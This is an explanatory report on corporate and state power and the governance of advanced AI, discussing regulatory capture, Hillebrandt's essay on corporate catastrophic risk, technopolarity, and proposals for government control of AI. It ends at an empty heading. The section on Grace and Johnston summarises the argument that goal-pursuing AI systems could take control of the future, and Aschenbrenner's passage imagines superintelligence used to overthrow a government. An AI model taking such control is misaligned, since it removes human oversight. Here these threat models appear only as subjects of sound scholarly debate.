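# Corporate power, state power and the long-run governance of advanced technology

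## What corporate power and state power are

Corporate power is the ability of business firms to shape what other people and organisations do, including governments. State power is the ability of a government to do the same on its own territory, and it ultimately rests on force. How the two compare is an old question in political economy that has become pressing again because private companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and own much of the computing infrastructure that governments run on. Scholars disagree about whether firms are gaining power relative to states, and about how much harm it would do if they were. The answer matters for who steers powerful technology and for how economies grow, since a firm with influence over the rules can use it to invest or to keep rivals out. It also matters for the environment, because the damage from production often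 falls on people who have no say in it.

### What a state can do and what a firm can do

A state can bind people to laws they voted against, tax them, imprison them if they refuse to pay, and conscript them in wartime. A firm has no such rights. The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, called the power to coerce the one basic resource that the state does not share "with even the mightiest of its citizens". An employer can dismiss a worker and an online platform can close an account, but a firm has to go to court to collect a debt from someone unwilling to pay. Political scientists often follow Max Weber, who defined the state as the organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within its territory. The word "legitimate" matters because drug cartels and private security contractors use violence too. The law has also allowed exceptions, such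 as the English East India Company, which kept its own army.

Firms can do things that most governments cannot. Training a leading AI model takes vast amounts of data and computing power, as well as scarce specialists, and Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, argue that these requirements favour the largest technology companies. They quote a French government commission which conceded that public power in this field "appears largely outmatched". Governments also rent computing infrastructure from firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the world market for cloud computing (data-centre capacity that customers use over the internet) in 2024, according to Bosoer (2026), in *Between retreat and return*, and some states depend on such companies even to run public services.

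Firms, unlike governments, can also move. A multinational can shift production between countries, or spread it over a supply chain so complex that no single regulator sees all of it. *States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2017) counts this mobility among the main sources of corporate power since the 1980s. It also notes that firms depend on states to provide security and enforce property rights, while states depend on firms to employ their citizens and supply a tax base. The balance differs greatly between states. Bosoer observes that the United States is among the few governments not demanding more control over its digital infrastructure, arguably because most of the companies concerned are American.

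### Four kinds of power

Scholars of business and politics commonly distinguish three kinds of power that firms hold. *The Power of Business* (Fuchs and Lederer, 2007) gives the standard account, which builds on earlier work by the political theorist Steven Lukes. A fourth kind, coercive power, belongs mainly to the state.

**Instrumental power** is influence that an actor buys or exerts directly, for instance by lobbying, giving campaign money or hiring former officials. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Trucks running between two stations competed with the railways, and Stigler took this pattern as incontrovertible evidence that the railways helped make the rule.

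**Structural power** is influence that an actor has because others depend on what it supplies, such as jobs, investment or infrastructure, even if it asks for nothing. Fuchs and Lederer cite the banks of the City of London, which can send billions of pounds abroad in seconds. That ability may influence a Labour government more than anything the banks' lobbyists say. A finance minister who drops a bank tax because she expects capital to leave has yielded to structural power, even if no bank has contacted her. Structural power is very hard to measure because unspoken threats leave no record.

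**Discursive power** is influence over what people take to be true, possible or legitimate. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gases, tried to exert it through public statements about climate change. Fuchs and Lederer call business's discursive power potentially fragile because it works only on people who have some trust in the speaker.

**Coercive power** is the ability to compel others by law or force, such as by taxing, fining or imprisoning them or seizing their property. A tax office uses coercive power when it takes unpaid tax directly from a company's bank account.

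States hold the other three kinds as well. When the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, it exploits China's dependence on that supply, and a government that runs a propaganda campaign seeks discursive power. Firms can substitute one kind for another. Fuchs and Lederer suggest that a business whose threat to leave is weak may lobby harder instead. A small lobbying budget is therefore poor evidence that a firm is weak, since its threat to leave may be strong enough that it doesn't need to lobby.

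Susan Strange, the scholar of international political economy whose work did most to open this debate, used "structural power" to mean the ability to shape the structures of the world economy within which other states and firms have to operate. Her usage includes some of what Fuchs and Lederer call discursive power. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean influence through dependence.

### State capacity

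State capacity is a government's practical ability to raise taxes, gather information, and make and enforce rules. A government with a legal right to tax can collect little if it does not know who lives in the country or what they earn. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2019) defines state capacity as the ability of state institutions to carry out official goals effectively, and divides it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and defending borders) and administrative capacity (designing policy, delivering services and regulating commerce).

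Hanson and Sigman combined 22 indicators into a yearly score of state capacity for countries from 1960 to 2015, and their discussion of those indicators shows how hard state capacity is to measure. A large army may mean a strong state, or one that a war is draining. Low tax revenue may mean that the government cannot collect more, or that it has chosen not to. The mix of taxes is more informative than the total, because an income tax requires records and a competent bureaucracy, while taxes on foreign trade are much easier to collect. Hanson and Sigman also found it difficult to separate the three dimensions of state capacity in the data, although they are distinct in theory.

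Their definition does not require the official goals to be good, so a repressive government can score well. A very corrupt government can too, if it still achieves what it sets out to do. Capacity in one field does not guarantee capacity in another. A state may be able to arrest anyone it likes but lack the engineers to inspect a chemical plant or judge a company's claims about the safety of an AI model.

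### Externalities and regulatory capture

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. If a paper mill pollutes a river, the mill and its customers share the gains from the sale, while people who fish downstream bear part of the cost. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a laboratory publishes a discovery that other firms can use for free. The market price gives the mill no reason to stop polluting, and governments often respond to such harms with a limit or a tax. The mill then has a reason to try to influence the officials who set these rules.

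Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The best-known explanation is Stigler's, although he never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. They also trace part of the reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who had shown why large groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. The core argument is that the benefits of a favour to an industry are concentrated on a few firms, while the costs to the public are spread across many people.

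Suppose a proposed rule would cost the mill 10 million dollars and spare the people downstream 15 million dollars in harm. Together they would be 5 million better off, so the rule is worth having. But the mill would gain by spending any sum up to 10 million to stop it, if the spending were certain to work. If lobbying would raise the chance of defeating the rule by only 50 percentage points, it would be worth up to 5 million to the mill.

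Now suppose the harm falls evenly on 1.5 million people, at 10 dollars each. None of them will spend more than 10 dollars to defend the rule, and even finding out about it may take more time than 10 dollars is worth to them. A single letter would hardly change the outcome, and a person who does nothing still enjoys the clean river if others save the rule. So the mill spends, say, 2 million dollars and defeats the rule. The mill is then 8 million dollars better off than under the rule, and the people downstream are 15 million dollars worse off.

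The result depends on how the harm is distributed. If the same 15 million fell on three fishing companies at 5 million each, they would have a strong reason to hire their own lobbyists. Stigler found weak evidence of this effect in occupational licensing, which limits the number of competitors. Most of the occupations he studied served the general public, but veterinarians served livestock farmers, a specific group with a shared interest in cheap treatment. States with more livestock relative to their rural population introduced veterinary licences later. He admitted that his statistical results on licensing were not robust.

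Elections do not easily correct the imbalance. Citizens vote rarely and on all issues at once, so hardly anyone votes based on a single pollution rule or import quota. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Stigler argues that a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten determined opponents at the next election, and cannot count on gratitude from a public that barely noticed the refusals.

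Stigler also explained why industries so often ask for rules instead of money. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year, though the industry would have been just as happy with 2.5 billion in cash. But cash would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. Restrictions on entry keep newcomers out, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek them. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator of airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

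Stigler claimed that industry, "as a rule", acquires regulation and that the regulation operates mainly for its benefit. This is too strong. Within a decade or so of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, and Carrigan and Coglianese add that the environmental and consumer movements won extensive new rules over industry opposition. They also question his evidence. Stigler showed that states with longer railway hauls, where trucks competed less with trains, allowed heavier trucks, which fits the railways' interest. But those states may have been thinly populated, so that heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A rule that suits an industry can also serve the public, so proving capture requires showing that the public lost. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 mathematical version of the theory, the regulator weighs political support from consumers as well as from industry, and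 so rarely gives either side everything. This version fits the evidence better, and it still predicts that regulation will tend to favor industry where a few firms stand to lose a great deal and the victims are many and scattered.

### Transformative technology and lock-in

Deregulation ended the airlines' protection after four decades. Two more terms describe the long-run worry, which is that nobody may be able to undo some arrangements.

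A transformative technology is one that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and advanced AI is the main candidate. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He applied it to future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples included systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs and systems that make major contributions to science. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such advances to cause a change of that size. The objection is fair, and it means that two people can agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree on whether it is transformative.

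Lock-in is a state of affairs so hard to reverse that it shapes the long-run future. It comes in degrees. A country that has built all its railways to one gauge can still change them, at great expense. A government that could watch every citizen at all times, and so stop opposition from forming, might be impossible to remove from within. A company could in principle reach a similar position if every ministry, including the one that regulates it, came to depend on systems that only that company could run.

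### Where the question comes from

The modern debate began with the spread of multinational companies after the Second World War. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* described states and multinationals as two systems, each useful to the other but in some ways hostile to it. Robert Gilpin replied that multinationals flourished because they suited the interests of the United States, the strongest state of the time. Susan Strange took the opposite view in *The Retreat of the State* (1996). She held that the borders of states no longer matched the limits of political authority over economy and society, and argued that heads of government might be the last to notice how much authority they had lost. In her view, governments' growing intervention in their citizens' daily lives helped to hide the loss. Two decades later, Babic and colleagues complained that students of international relations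 had largely ignored her, and that those who did study the matter treated either the state or the corporation as dominant. They proposed to treat the two as actors side by side, each using the other to increase its own power. Large technology companies had risen by then, and the debate soon acquired new terms, such as Ian Bremmer's "technopolar" for a world order in which such companies rival states in geopolitical influence. Meanwhile, a separate line of thought, to which Karnofsky's essay belongs, had begun to address the same companies out of concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The two lines of thought now overlap. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) uses Strange's work to explain why governments that want national power from AI have reason to rely on the companies that build it instead of restraining them.

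Three views have come out of this history. The first is that firms are outgrowing states, and that their money, expertise and infrastructure are putting decisions about the long-run future beyond public control. The second is that states still rule, because a government willing to use its coercive power can make any firm obey, and that this same power makes states the greater danger. The third is that firms and states are merging, each supplying what the other lacks, and that their joint power is the main concern.

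## The view that firms are outgrowing states and endangering the long run

Hillebrandt (2019) stated this view most explicitly in *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)*. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously damage human welfare across the world, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and Hillebrandt called his own claims very uncertain and speculative. His four premises were that corporations grow ever larger and that, over time, they become exponentially more powerful, cause exponentially more regulatory capture and produce exponentially larger externalities. He concluded that if all four are true, the harm from large, unregulated firms will eventually reach catastrophic scale.

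### The four premises

Hillebrandt first argues that firms have an incentive to grow because larger firms can often produce more cheaply. Cross-border mergers have also allowed them to expand beyond their home markets. Over roughly two decades, the revenues of the 500 largest American companies rose from 58 to 73 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and those of the largest 100 rose from 33 to 46 per cent.

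Larks, a commenter on the forum and former equity analyst, thought these figures very misleading. A company that makes and installs solar panels records revenue once, when the customer pays. If it splits in two, the factory also records a sale to the installer, so total revenue rises without any increase in production. The revenues also include foreign sales, which had grown with globalisation. Hillebrandt replied that he wanted to compare the largest companies with the largest state, wherever the companies earned their money. This answers the point about foreign sales but not the one about double counting.

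To support the second premise, he assumes that power is roughly proportional to the resources an actor can spend on its goals, so he compares company revenues with tax revenues, a crude measure at best. He adds that firms can pool their money in trade associations, while governments have already committed most of theirs (over 70 per cent of the American federal budget goes on entitlements and other mandatory spending). Larks answered that a legislature can cut benefits, whereas McDonald's cannot stop buying potatoes. Neither side, then, has much money to spare for politics, and firms spend surprisingly little on it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the largest corporate spender on lobbying in the United States in 2018, at just under 23 million dollars. Hillebrandt thought that lobbying budgets could rise to the level of Apple's marketing budget, which was over a billion dollars, more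 than forty times what Alphabet spent on lobbying.

The third premise is that capture grows. Hillebrandt's evidence is that governments have become weaker while lobbying has increased. The average corporate tax rate around the world fell from 47 per cent in 1980 to 23 per cent in 2018 (from 39 to 26 per cent when weighted by the size of each economy). Between 1979 and 2005, the committee staff of the US House of Representatives and the staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, each fell by about 40 per cent. American corporations spend about 3 billion dollars a year on lobbying. These figures fit the premise but don't establish it, because a legislature may cut tax rates or its own staff for reasons unrelated to capture, and a rise in lobbying doesn't prove that the public lost.

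The last premise concerns externalities. Hillebrandt lists tobacco, which might kill a billion people prematurely, along with obesity, factory farming, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis. He grants that smokers and overeaters bear some of the harm themselves. He also accepts that big companies have so far done more good than harm, and expects the benefits to grow exponentially too. But he worries that what is profitable differs slightly from what is good for everyone, and that destroying value is easier than creating it. A powerful organisation that pursues profit relentlessly could then turn a small difference into a very large harm.

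### Sovereignty over digital space

Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, had a better argument than revenue for thinking that firms have gained power relative to states. In "The Technopolar Moment", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, he argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space because they created it, write its rules and decide who may use it. Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* illustrates this with the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without being told to by any government, Facebook and Twitter quickly removed President Trump from their platforms, the payment companies PayPal and Stripe cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that the rioters had used to organise.

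According to Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), technology firms have two advantages over states: they control digital space, and they supply a growing share of the infrastructure that modern societies run on, such as cloud services, payment systems and telecommunications. Both advantages should grow as more of life moves online, so Bremmer's argument that firms are gaining power relative to states does not depend on their revenue.

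Bremmer contrasts these firms with older giants such as the East India Company, which in his account operated in physical space and through governments that remained at least nominally in charge. This understates the older case, since that company had an army. The events of January 2021 show that a few firms have the structural power to exclude even a president from services on which public life depends, but not that they would have prevailed if the government had ordered them to do something else. Bremmer concedes that companies are legal creations of the state, and that their servers, staff and money are on territory that states control, but he argues that governments may be unable or unwilling to use that control. A later article, *Digital disintegration*, goes further and describes a handful of AI companies as operating "beyond the reach of domestic regulation". Yet it also describes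 governments restricting chip exports and banning foreign platforms, which suggests that regulation reaches further than the article claims.

### Investment that can leave

*Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarises a 1982 article in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a reason why governments might fail to regulate even if nobody had captured them. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, for example, employers would hire fewer people and some would invest abroad, so unemployment would rise. This automatic punishment is a form of structural power. A government can forbid a firm to pollute, but it cannot command people to invest or hire, so it has to offer them inducements. Politicians know this and drop many reforms before proposing them. Lindblom concluded that the market imprisons policy-making, although it doesn't stop all change.

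The threat works because voters blame the government for a bad economy. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* describes Lindblom's later view that officials listen to business because high unemployment brings governments down. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same relationship between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

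Lindblom's mechanism makes Hillebrandt's third premise more plausible, because an honest and well-funded regulator may still hold back. But the mechanism does not depend on the size of firms, so breaking up large ones would mostly leave it in place. A thousand small manufacturers would also invest less if a new rule cut their expected profits. Lindblom therefore described a standing condition of market democracies, which gets worse only if capital becomes more mobile or governments come to depend on fewer investors.

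Holding back can also be the right decision. If doubling the minimum wage really would cause mass unemployment, a government that refuses to do it spares its citizens harm. Farrelly agrees, and wants governments to press ahead only when the likely benefits of a reform exceed the likely punishment. The danger for the long run is that the punishment arrives before the next election, while many of the people who would benefit from reforms such as a cleaner environment are too young to vote or not yet born.

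### Whether harm rises faster than size

Hillebrandt's essay claimed that breaking up big corporations would reduce their externalities. Larks objected with an example of two factories. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company owns both and that each releases 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. If the company is split into two companies with one factory each, the total is still 200 tonnes. Larks added that the total might rise slightly, since small firms are often slower to adopt new technology.

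Breaking up a firm reduces total harm only if harm rises more than proportionally with firm size. If a firm of size *s* does harm proportional to *s* raised to the power *a*, splitting it into *n* equal firms multiplies the total harm by *n* to the power (1 − *a*). With *a* = 1, as with the factories, nothing changes. With *a* = 2, splitting a firm into two equal firms cuts the harm by half. With *a* = 0.5, because large firms are cleaner for their size, the same split raises the harm by about 41 per cent.

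The word "exponentially" obscures this condition because it describes growth over time, not how harm varies with size. Anything that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, including the world economy. Suppose that corporate externalities cost 2 per cent of world output and that both grow at 3 per cent a year. The harm then grows exponentially but stays at 2 per cent of output. If the harm grew at 5 per cent a year instead, it would reach half of world output after about 167 years if nobody acted to reduce it. So the conclusion requires either that harm outgrow the economy for a very long time or that a technology be able to cause a catastrophe all at once. Hillebrandt's evidence does not establish that harm will outgrow the economy for that long.

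Hillebrandt conceded much of this in the comments on his essay. When a reader, Khorton, said she saw evidence that capture was rising but none that the rise was exponential, he replied that he had not modelled it with data. He cited lobbying by American banks, which rose from $36.3 million in 1999 to $88.2 million in 2014 and also grew relative to the size of the industry. But he linked to a chart of lobbying in general that he admitted "paints a different picture". He conceded to Larks that externalities might not always increase with size, but still thought that large firms, being better at most things, should also be better at profiting from untaxed harms. In a revised version of the essay, he kept the word "exponentially" but said that limiting the size of firms is not a good policy and that a break-up "might" reduce externalities.

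The weaker claim that regulatory capture increases with company size remains plausible. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of pollution, and a proposed rule would halve this at a cost of 3 million dollars per factory. A lobbying campaign costing 4 million would be certain to defeat the rule. A company that owns both factories would spend the 4 million to save 6 million, and pollution would stay at 200 tonnes. If the factories had separate owners, neither would spend 4 million to save 3 million, so the rule would pass and pollution would fall to 100 tonnes. The factories are identical in both cases, and harm rises faster than company size only because the larger owner saves enough to make defeating the rule worthwhile.

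However, the separate owners could split the cost at 2 million each, and both would gain. Hillebrandt says that companies routinely do this through trade associations, which he counts as a further source of corporate power. But if associations worked perfectly, an industry of small firms would lobby just as effectively as one giant firm. His argument holds only if cooperation between firms is difficult enough that a merger makes a difference. This is likely in some industries, since each firm would prefer the others to pay, but it has to be shown case by case.

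### Firms as the distal cause

Hillebrandt also argues that corporations are already the distal cause of most catastrophic risks from new technology, meaning that they set the more immediate causes in motion. Companies spend more on research and development than governments do, and they are the main developers of AI. Private contractors help build nuclear weapons in the United States, Britain, France and India. He also cites work on how the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industry helped weaken a plan for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and influenced the American decision to reject the plan. He argues that regulators who deal with one technology at a time will keep facing new risks, while restraining corporations in general would reduce all of these risks together, including those from technologies not yet invented.

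The biotechnology case is the strongest of these, because companies appear to have weakened a safeguard that others wanted. The nuclear case is much weaker, because although contractors lobby for nuclear programmes, governments order the weapons and decide whether to use them. States also had biological weapons long before there was a modern biotechnology industry. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, report that 15 countries are known to have run biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. They expect competition to push both nations and corporations to deploy unsafe AI systems. Hillebrandt likewise blames competitive pressure for the risk from AI. If competition is the underlying cause, it would remain even if only governments built AI, as long as those governments were rivals.

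The evidence fits better with the view that corporate power can be an existential risk factor than with the view that it is the root of every danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor is a state of affairs that makes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that a state and a large company could race each other to develop AI, and that both might neglect safety as a result. Hillebrandt also claimed that firms pose a larger catastrophic threat than states. He then agreed with Larks that states have historically created more risks, such as nuclear war, but the claim remains in the revised essay.

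### A fund that pays the regulators

Hillebrandt's most original remedy adapts an investment strategy called mission hedging. A foundation that fights climate change might buy shares in oil companies so that it has more money when people burn more oil. Similarly, a government could set up a sovereign wealth fund that holds shares in every company and uses each company's dividends to pay the officials who regulate it, so that their budget grows with the company.

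Suppose the fund owns 1 per cent of every firm and firms pay out 2 per cent of their market value in annual dividends (all figures are invented). A company worth 1 trillion dollars pays 20 billion in dividends, and the fund receives 200 million of that for the team that regulates the company. A company worth 50 billion provides 10 million for its regulators. If the first company's value and dividend both double, its regulators get 400 million without a vote in the legislature, where the company's lobbyists could have opposed the increase. The 1 per cent stake in the larger company cost 10 billion. The fund's advantage is that the increase is automatic, since the government could have paid the 200 million out of taxes.

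The obvious weakness is that regulators would profit from the firms they regulate. If a strict new rule cut the large company's dividend by 10 per cent, its regulators would lose 20 million dollars a year, enough to employ 100 people at 200,000 each. MichaelA raised this problem in the comments on Hillebrandt's essay and suggested that the fund might worsen regulatory capture, which he suspected was a bigger problem than a shortage of money. Hillebrandt replied that regulators don't have much influence on a company's fortunes, and that salaries would not depend directly on dividends. The first reply weakens the case for his proposal. If the harm comes from profitable externalities, an effective regulator has to reduce those profits, and there is little reason to give a larger budget to one that can't.

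He also suggested paying regulators from the dividends of a whole industry, so that they would lose less by acting against a single firm. If the large company supplied a twentieth of the industry's dividends, the same rule would cut the regulators' budget by only 0.5 per cent. But a rule that cut profits across the industry by 10 per cent would still cut the budget by 10 per cent. The budget would also no longer follow the growth of any particular firm.

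Dividends also don't reliably track how dangerous a company is. A fast-growing company that reinvests all its profits pays none, so its regulators would receive nothing during the years when it was gaining power most quickly. In a financial crisis, banks cut their dividends just when their supervisors have most to do. Selling some of the shares each year would provide money while a company was growing, but it would not solve the problem of crises, because share prices fall then too. Another commenter, Ramiro, feared that companies would compete for the favour of a state that owned their shares, and that corrupt politicians would take advantage of this.

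Hillebrandt later proposed a variant in which the government invests the fines it collects. The European Union had fined Google about 10 billion dollars, he noted, and the money went into the general budget. Invested at the same 2 per cent, it would pay for 200 million dollars of digital regulation a year. Regulators would then have reason both to punish harmful conduct and to avoid ruining the industry. They might also favour large fines over rules that prevent the harm.

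### Wider ownership and less tax avoidance

Wider ownership is meant to change what shareholders want. In the earlier example, a paper mill's pollution saves it 10 million dollars and costs the people downstream 15 million. Shareholders who live elsewhere want the pollution to continue. If the people downstream owned the whole mill, they would gain 10 million as owners and lose 15 million as residents, so they would want it to stop. Hillebrandt proposes widening ownership through sovereign wealth funds and tax incentives to buy foreign shares. American investors held 78 per cent of their share portfolios in American companies, although these made up only about a third of the world market. But millions of small owners are as hard to organise as millions of people who each suffer a small harm, and people who are too poor to own shares, or not yet born, would be left out.

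Hillebrandt's third remedy is to reduce tax avoidance. Large companies can shift profits abroad, so they often pay a lower rate than small ones. He suggests that each company should state the value of its subsidiary in a country, pay tax on that value, and have to sell the subsidiary to anyone who offers that price. At a rate of 5 per cent, a company that values its subsidiary at 10 billion dollars owes 500 million. If it states 1 billion, it owes only 50 million, but a rival could then buy a business worth 10 billion for 1 billion. The threat of a forced sale is weaker where the subsidiary is worth little without the parent company's software or brand, as is often the case in technology. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a more conventional plan by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, for a global minimum corporate tax, which would limit how far countries can undercut one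 another.

Larks objected to the whole programme, arguing that power taken from firms does not disappear. Most of these remedies would give governments more money, more shares in companies or more officials, and governments have brought the world close to nuclear war. Hillebrandt answered that a fund could own shares without interfering much in the market, and that tax incentives for private investors would leave the choice of shares to individuals. He wanted altruists to worry about corporate power as well as state power, but the safety of his remedies depends on the governments that would carry them out.

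## The view that states still rule and are the greater danger

Larks's reply to Hillebrandt is an example of a view that combines two claims. The first is that states hold the deciding power, so a government that really wants something from a firm will get it. The second is that governments are the greater danger, because the largest risks come from the most powerful organisations. People can accept either claim without the other. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI, and considered this the only sane option.

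### Drezner's case against technopolarity

Bremmer's idea of a technopolar world got new attention in late 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter. *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, answered that the past year's news showed states tightening their hold on technology companies. China's government had asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American firm, and a TikTok insider told the *Washington Post* that the government would rather see the company die. The US Commerce Department imposed new limits on chip sales to China even though they hurt Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and he did not argue when a European commissioner reminded him that Twitter would have to follow European rules.

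Marxists describe the state as structurally dependent on capital, an idea close to Lindblom's. Drezner's main point is that capital often depends on the state instead. If the European Union shut Twitter out, Twitter would lose an entire market, while Europeans would lose one website among many. A firm has more leverage when it supplies something that a government cannot get elsewhere.

Some of Drezner's evidence concerns investors and users rather than states. He mentions the collapse of Meta's share price in 2022 and Facebook's trouble attracting young people, which suggest that corporate power can fade quickly but do not show that governments can override it. His other cases involve the United States, China and the European Union. He writes that Musk was trying not to anger "any government that he cannot afford to ignore", which implies that Musk can ignore some governments. These cases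 are also all open confrontations, so they leave out the reforms that governments quietly drop for fear of losing investment.

Drezner grants that some multinationals can exert power "for a generation or two". He adds that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye said something similar half a century ago, and that decades of later scholarship found world politics had not been transformed. But a generation could be long enough to matter if a firm used it to build something nobody could undo.

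Joel Mathis, in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, noted that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, and that so far no such company has done this to a government. He was writing just after Apple removed a Koran app at China's request. The East India Company is a historical exception, since it conquered large parts of India, though the British state eventually took its territories away. For today's technology companies, the asymmetry is a good reason to expect that a large state will win a fight it chooses to have, but it leaves open how often states will choose to fight.

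### Grace, Johnston and the most powerful organisations

The claim that governments are the greater danger came up in a dispute about AI. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) examines the standard argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity (an existential risk, or "x-risk"). According to that argument, AI systems will probably pursue goals, and it is very hard to give them goals that are good for people. Systems more capable than humans would then take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating resources.

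Grace replaced the AI systems in the argument with corporations and found that it still seemed to work. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A firm that maximises revenue may do useful things for a while and then gain enough influence to harm society openly. It also has far more intelligence at its disposal than any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations should end up controlling the future and ruining it, but most people do not consider them an existential threat, so Grace concluded that the argument proves too much. A defender could answer that corporations consist of humans who can partly restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to take over, but would then have to add these conditions to the argument about AI and show that AI systems are different. Grace did think that corporations cause real problems, which people have so far been able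 to keep under control.

David Johnston replied that the argument should look at governments instead of corporations, because those of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the most powerful AI systems pose the largest risks, the most powerful human organisations should too. His main evidence was that governments have built nuclear stockpiles that many people regard as a serious threat to human flourishing, and have apparently come close to using them many times. This danger resembles the rapid catastrophe in the AI argument, though Johnston thought it less severe.

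The slow version also has a parallel. Some governments have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But none has ever ruled everyone, and none seems able to last for ever. Johnston thought it plausible, but not probable, that technological and economic change could end both patterns. A government that ruled everyone and could not fall would be an extreme case of lock-in.

The nuclear record shows that governments have created risks on a scale that no firm has matched. It is much weaker evidence that governments are more dangerous by nature, because they do not let firms compete with them in this field. Johnston conceded that governments would obviously not allow a corporation to keep its own nuclear arsenal, and that some corporations might well have kept one if they could. If corporations were the most powerful organisations on Earth, they might have behaved in much the same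 way.

His evidence therefore fits the simpler idea that great power is dangerous whoever holds it. We may also have to accept some danger from governments to avoid something worse. Aschenbrenner calls it an enormous achievement that governments have the biggest guns, because people now settle disputes in court instead of by fighting. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the world would probably be less safe if fifty companies had them too, even if each company were better run than the average government.

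### Firms that can refuse

If power is dangerous whoever holds it, there is a case for keeping it divided. A government already has police, prisons and an army. An independent company that builds AI can refuse to help the government spy on its critics. If the government owned the company, it would control both the force and the technology, and nobody outside the government could refuse to help. Taking power from firms to protect the public could therefore leave the public facing a single organisation with more power than either the government or the firms had before.

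Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, describe a scenario in which fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI development. It ends up sharing a monopoly over computing resources, algorithms and talent with a few allies, and other governments may then start their own programmes for fear of being left behind. They wrote the scenario to prompt discussion among experts, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't show how likely it is. Juraj Bednar (2024), in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, opposed any role for governments and militaries. He thought the result could be like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, with many deaths "because someone wants to try it out". He wanted AI companies to work in the open or to pay for their own security.

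Aschenbrenner argues that private firms are not a suitable check on the government. Americans rely on courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain their government's use of nuclear weapons, rather than on companies with arsenals of their own, and these safeguards have lasted for centuries. The special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning weakens his own position, because if AI replaced soldiers and officials, a president would no longer need their cooperation and they could no longer stop an illegal order by refusing it.

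A firm's refusal gives less protection when more firms can do the work. Suppose a government wants a system to track its critics, and each company able to build one has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. With one such company, the government has a 20 per cent chance of getting the system; with four, it needs only one to agree, and its chance rises to 59 per cent. When the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for barring two military uses of its models, OpenAI signed a defence contract, although it claimed to have kept the same safeguards. A refusal can still cause delay and alert the public, which matters if courts or voters can act on the warning.

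The firm's right to refuse is also open to question. David Wroe, in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* (2026), argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, so it has a legitimacy that a company cannot have. Voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it might be better if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks) were a government project.

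A firm that declines a government contract needs no democratic mandate if the government can go to a competitor, because the firm isn't governing anybody. If it is the only possible supplier, however, its refusal overrides an elected government. So the refusals that restrain a government most are also the hardest to justify democratically. The lack of a mandate matters less where citizens cannot vote their rulers out, and it would be strange to criticise a Chinese company for lacking a mandate to resist the Communist Party. Even in a democracy, an election comes too late for someone who is already under surveillance. These points support refusing to take part in abuse, but they do not show that a handful of executives should decide how everyone else uses the technology.

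### The forecast of a government takeover

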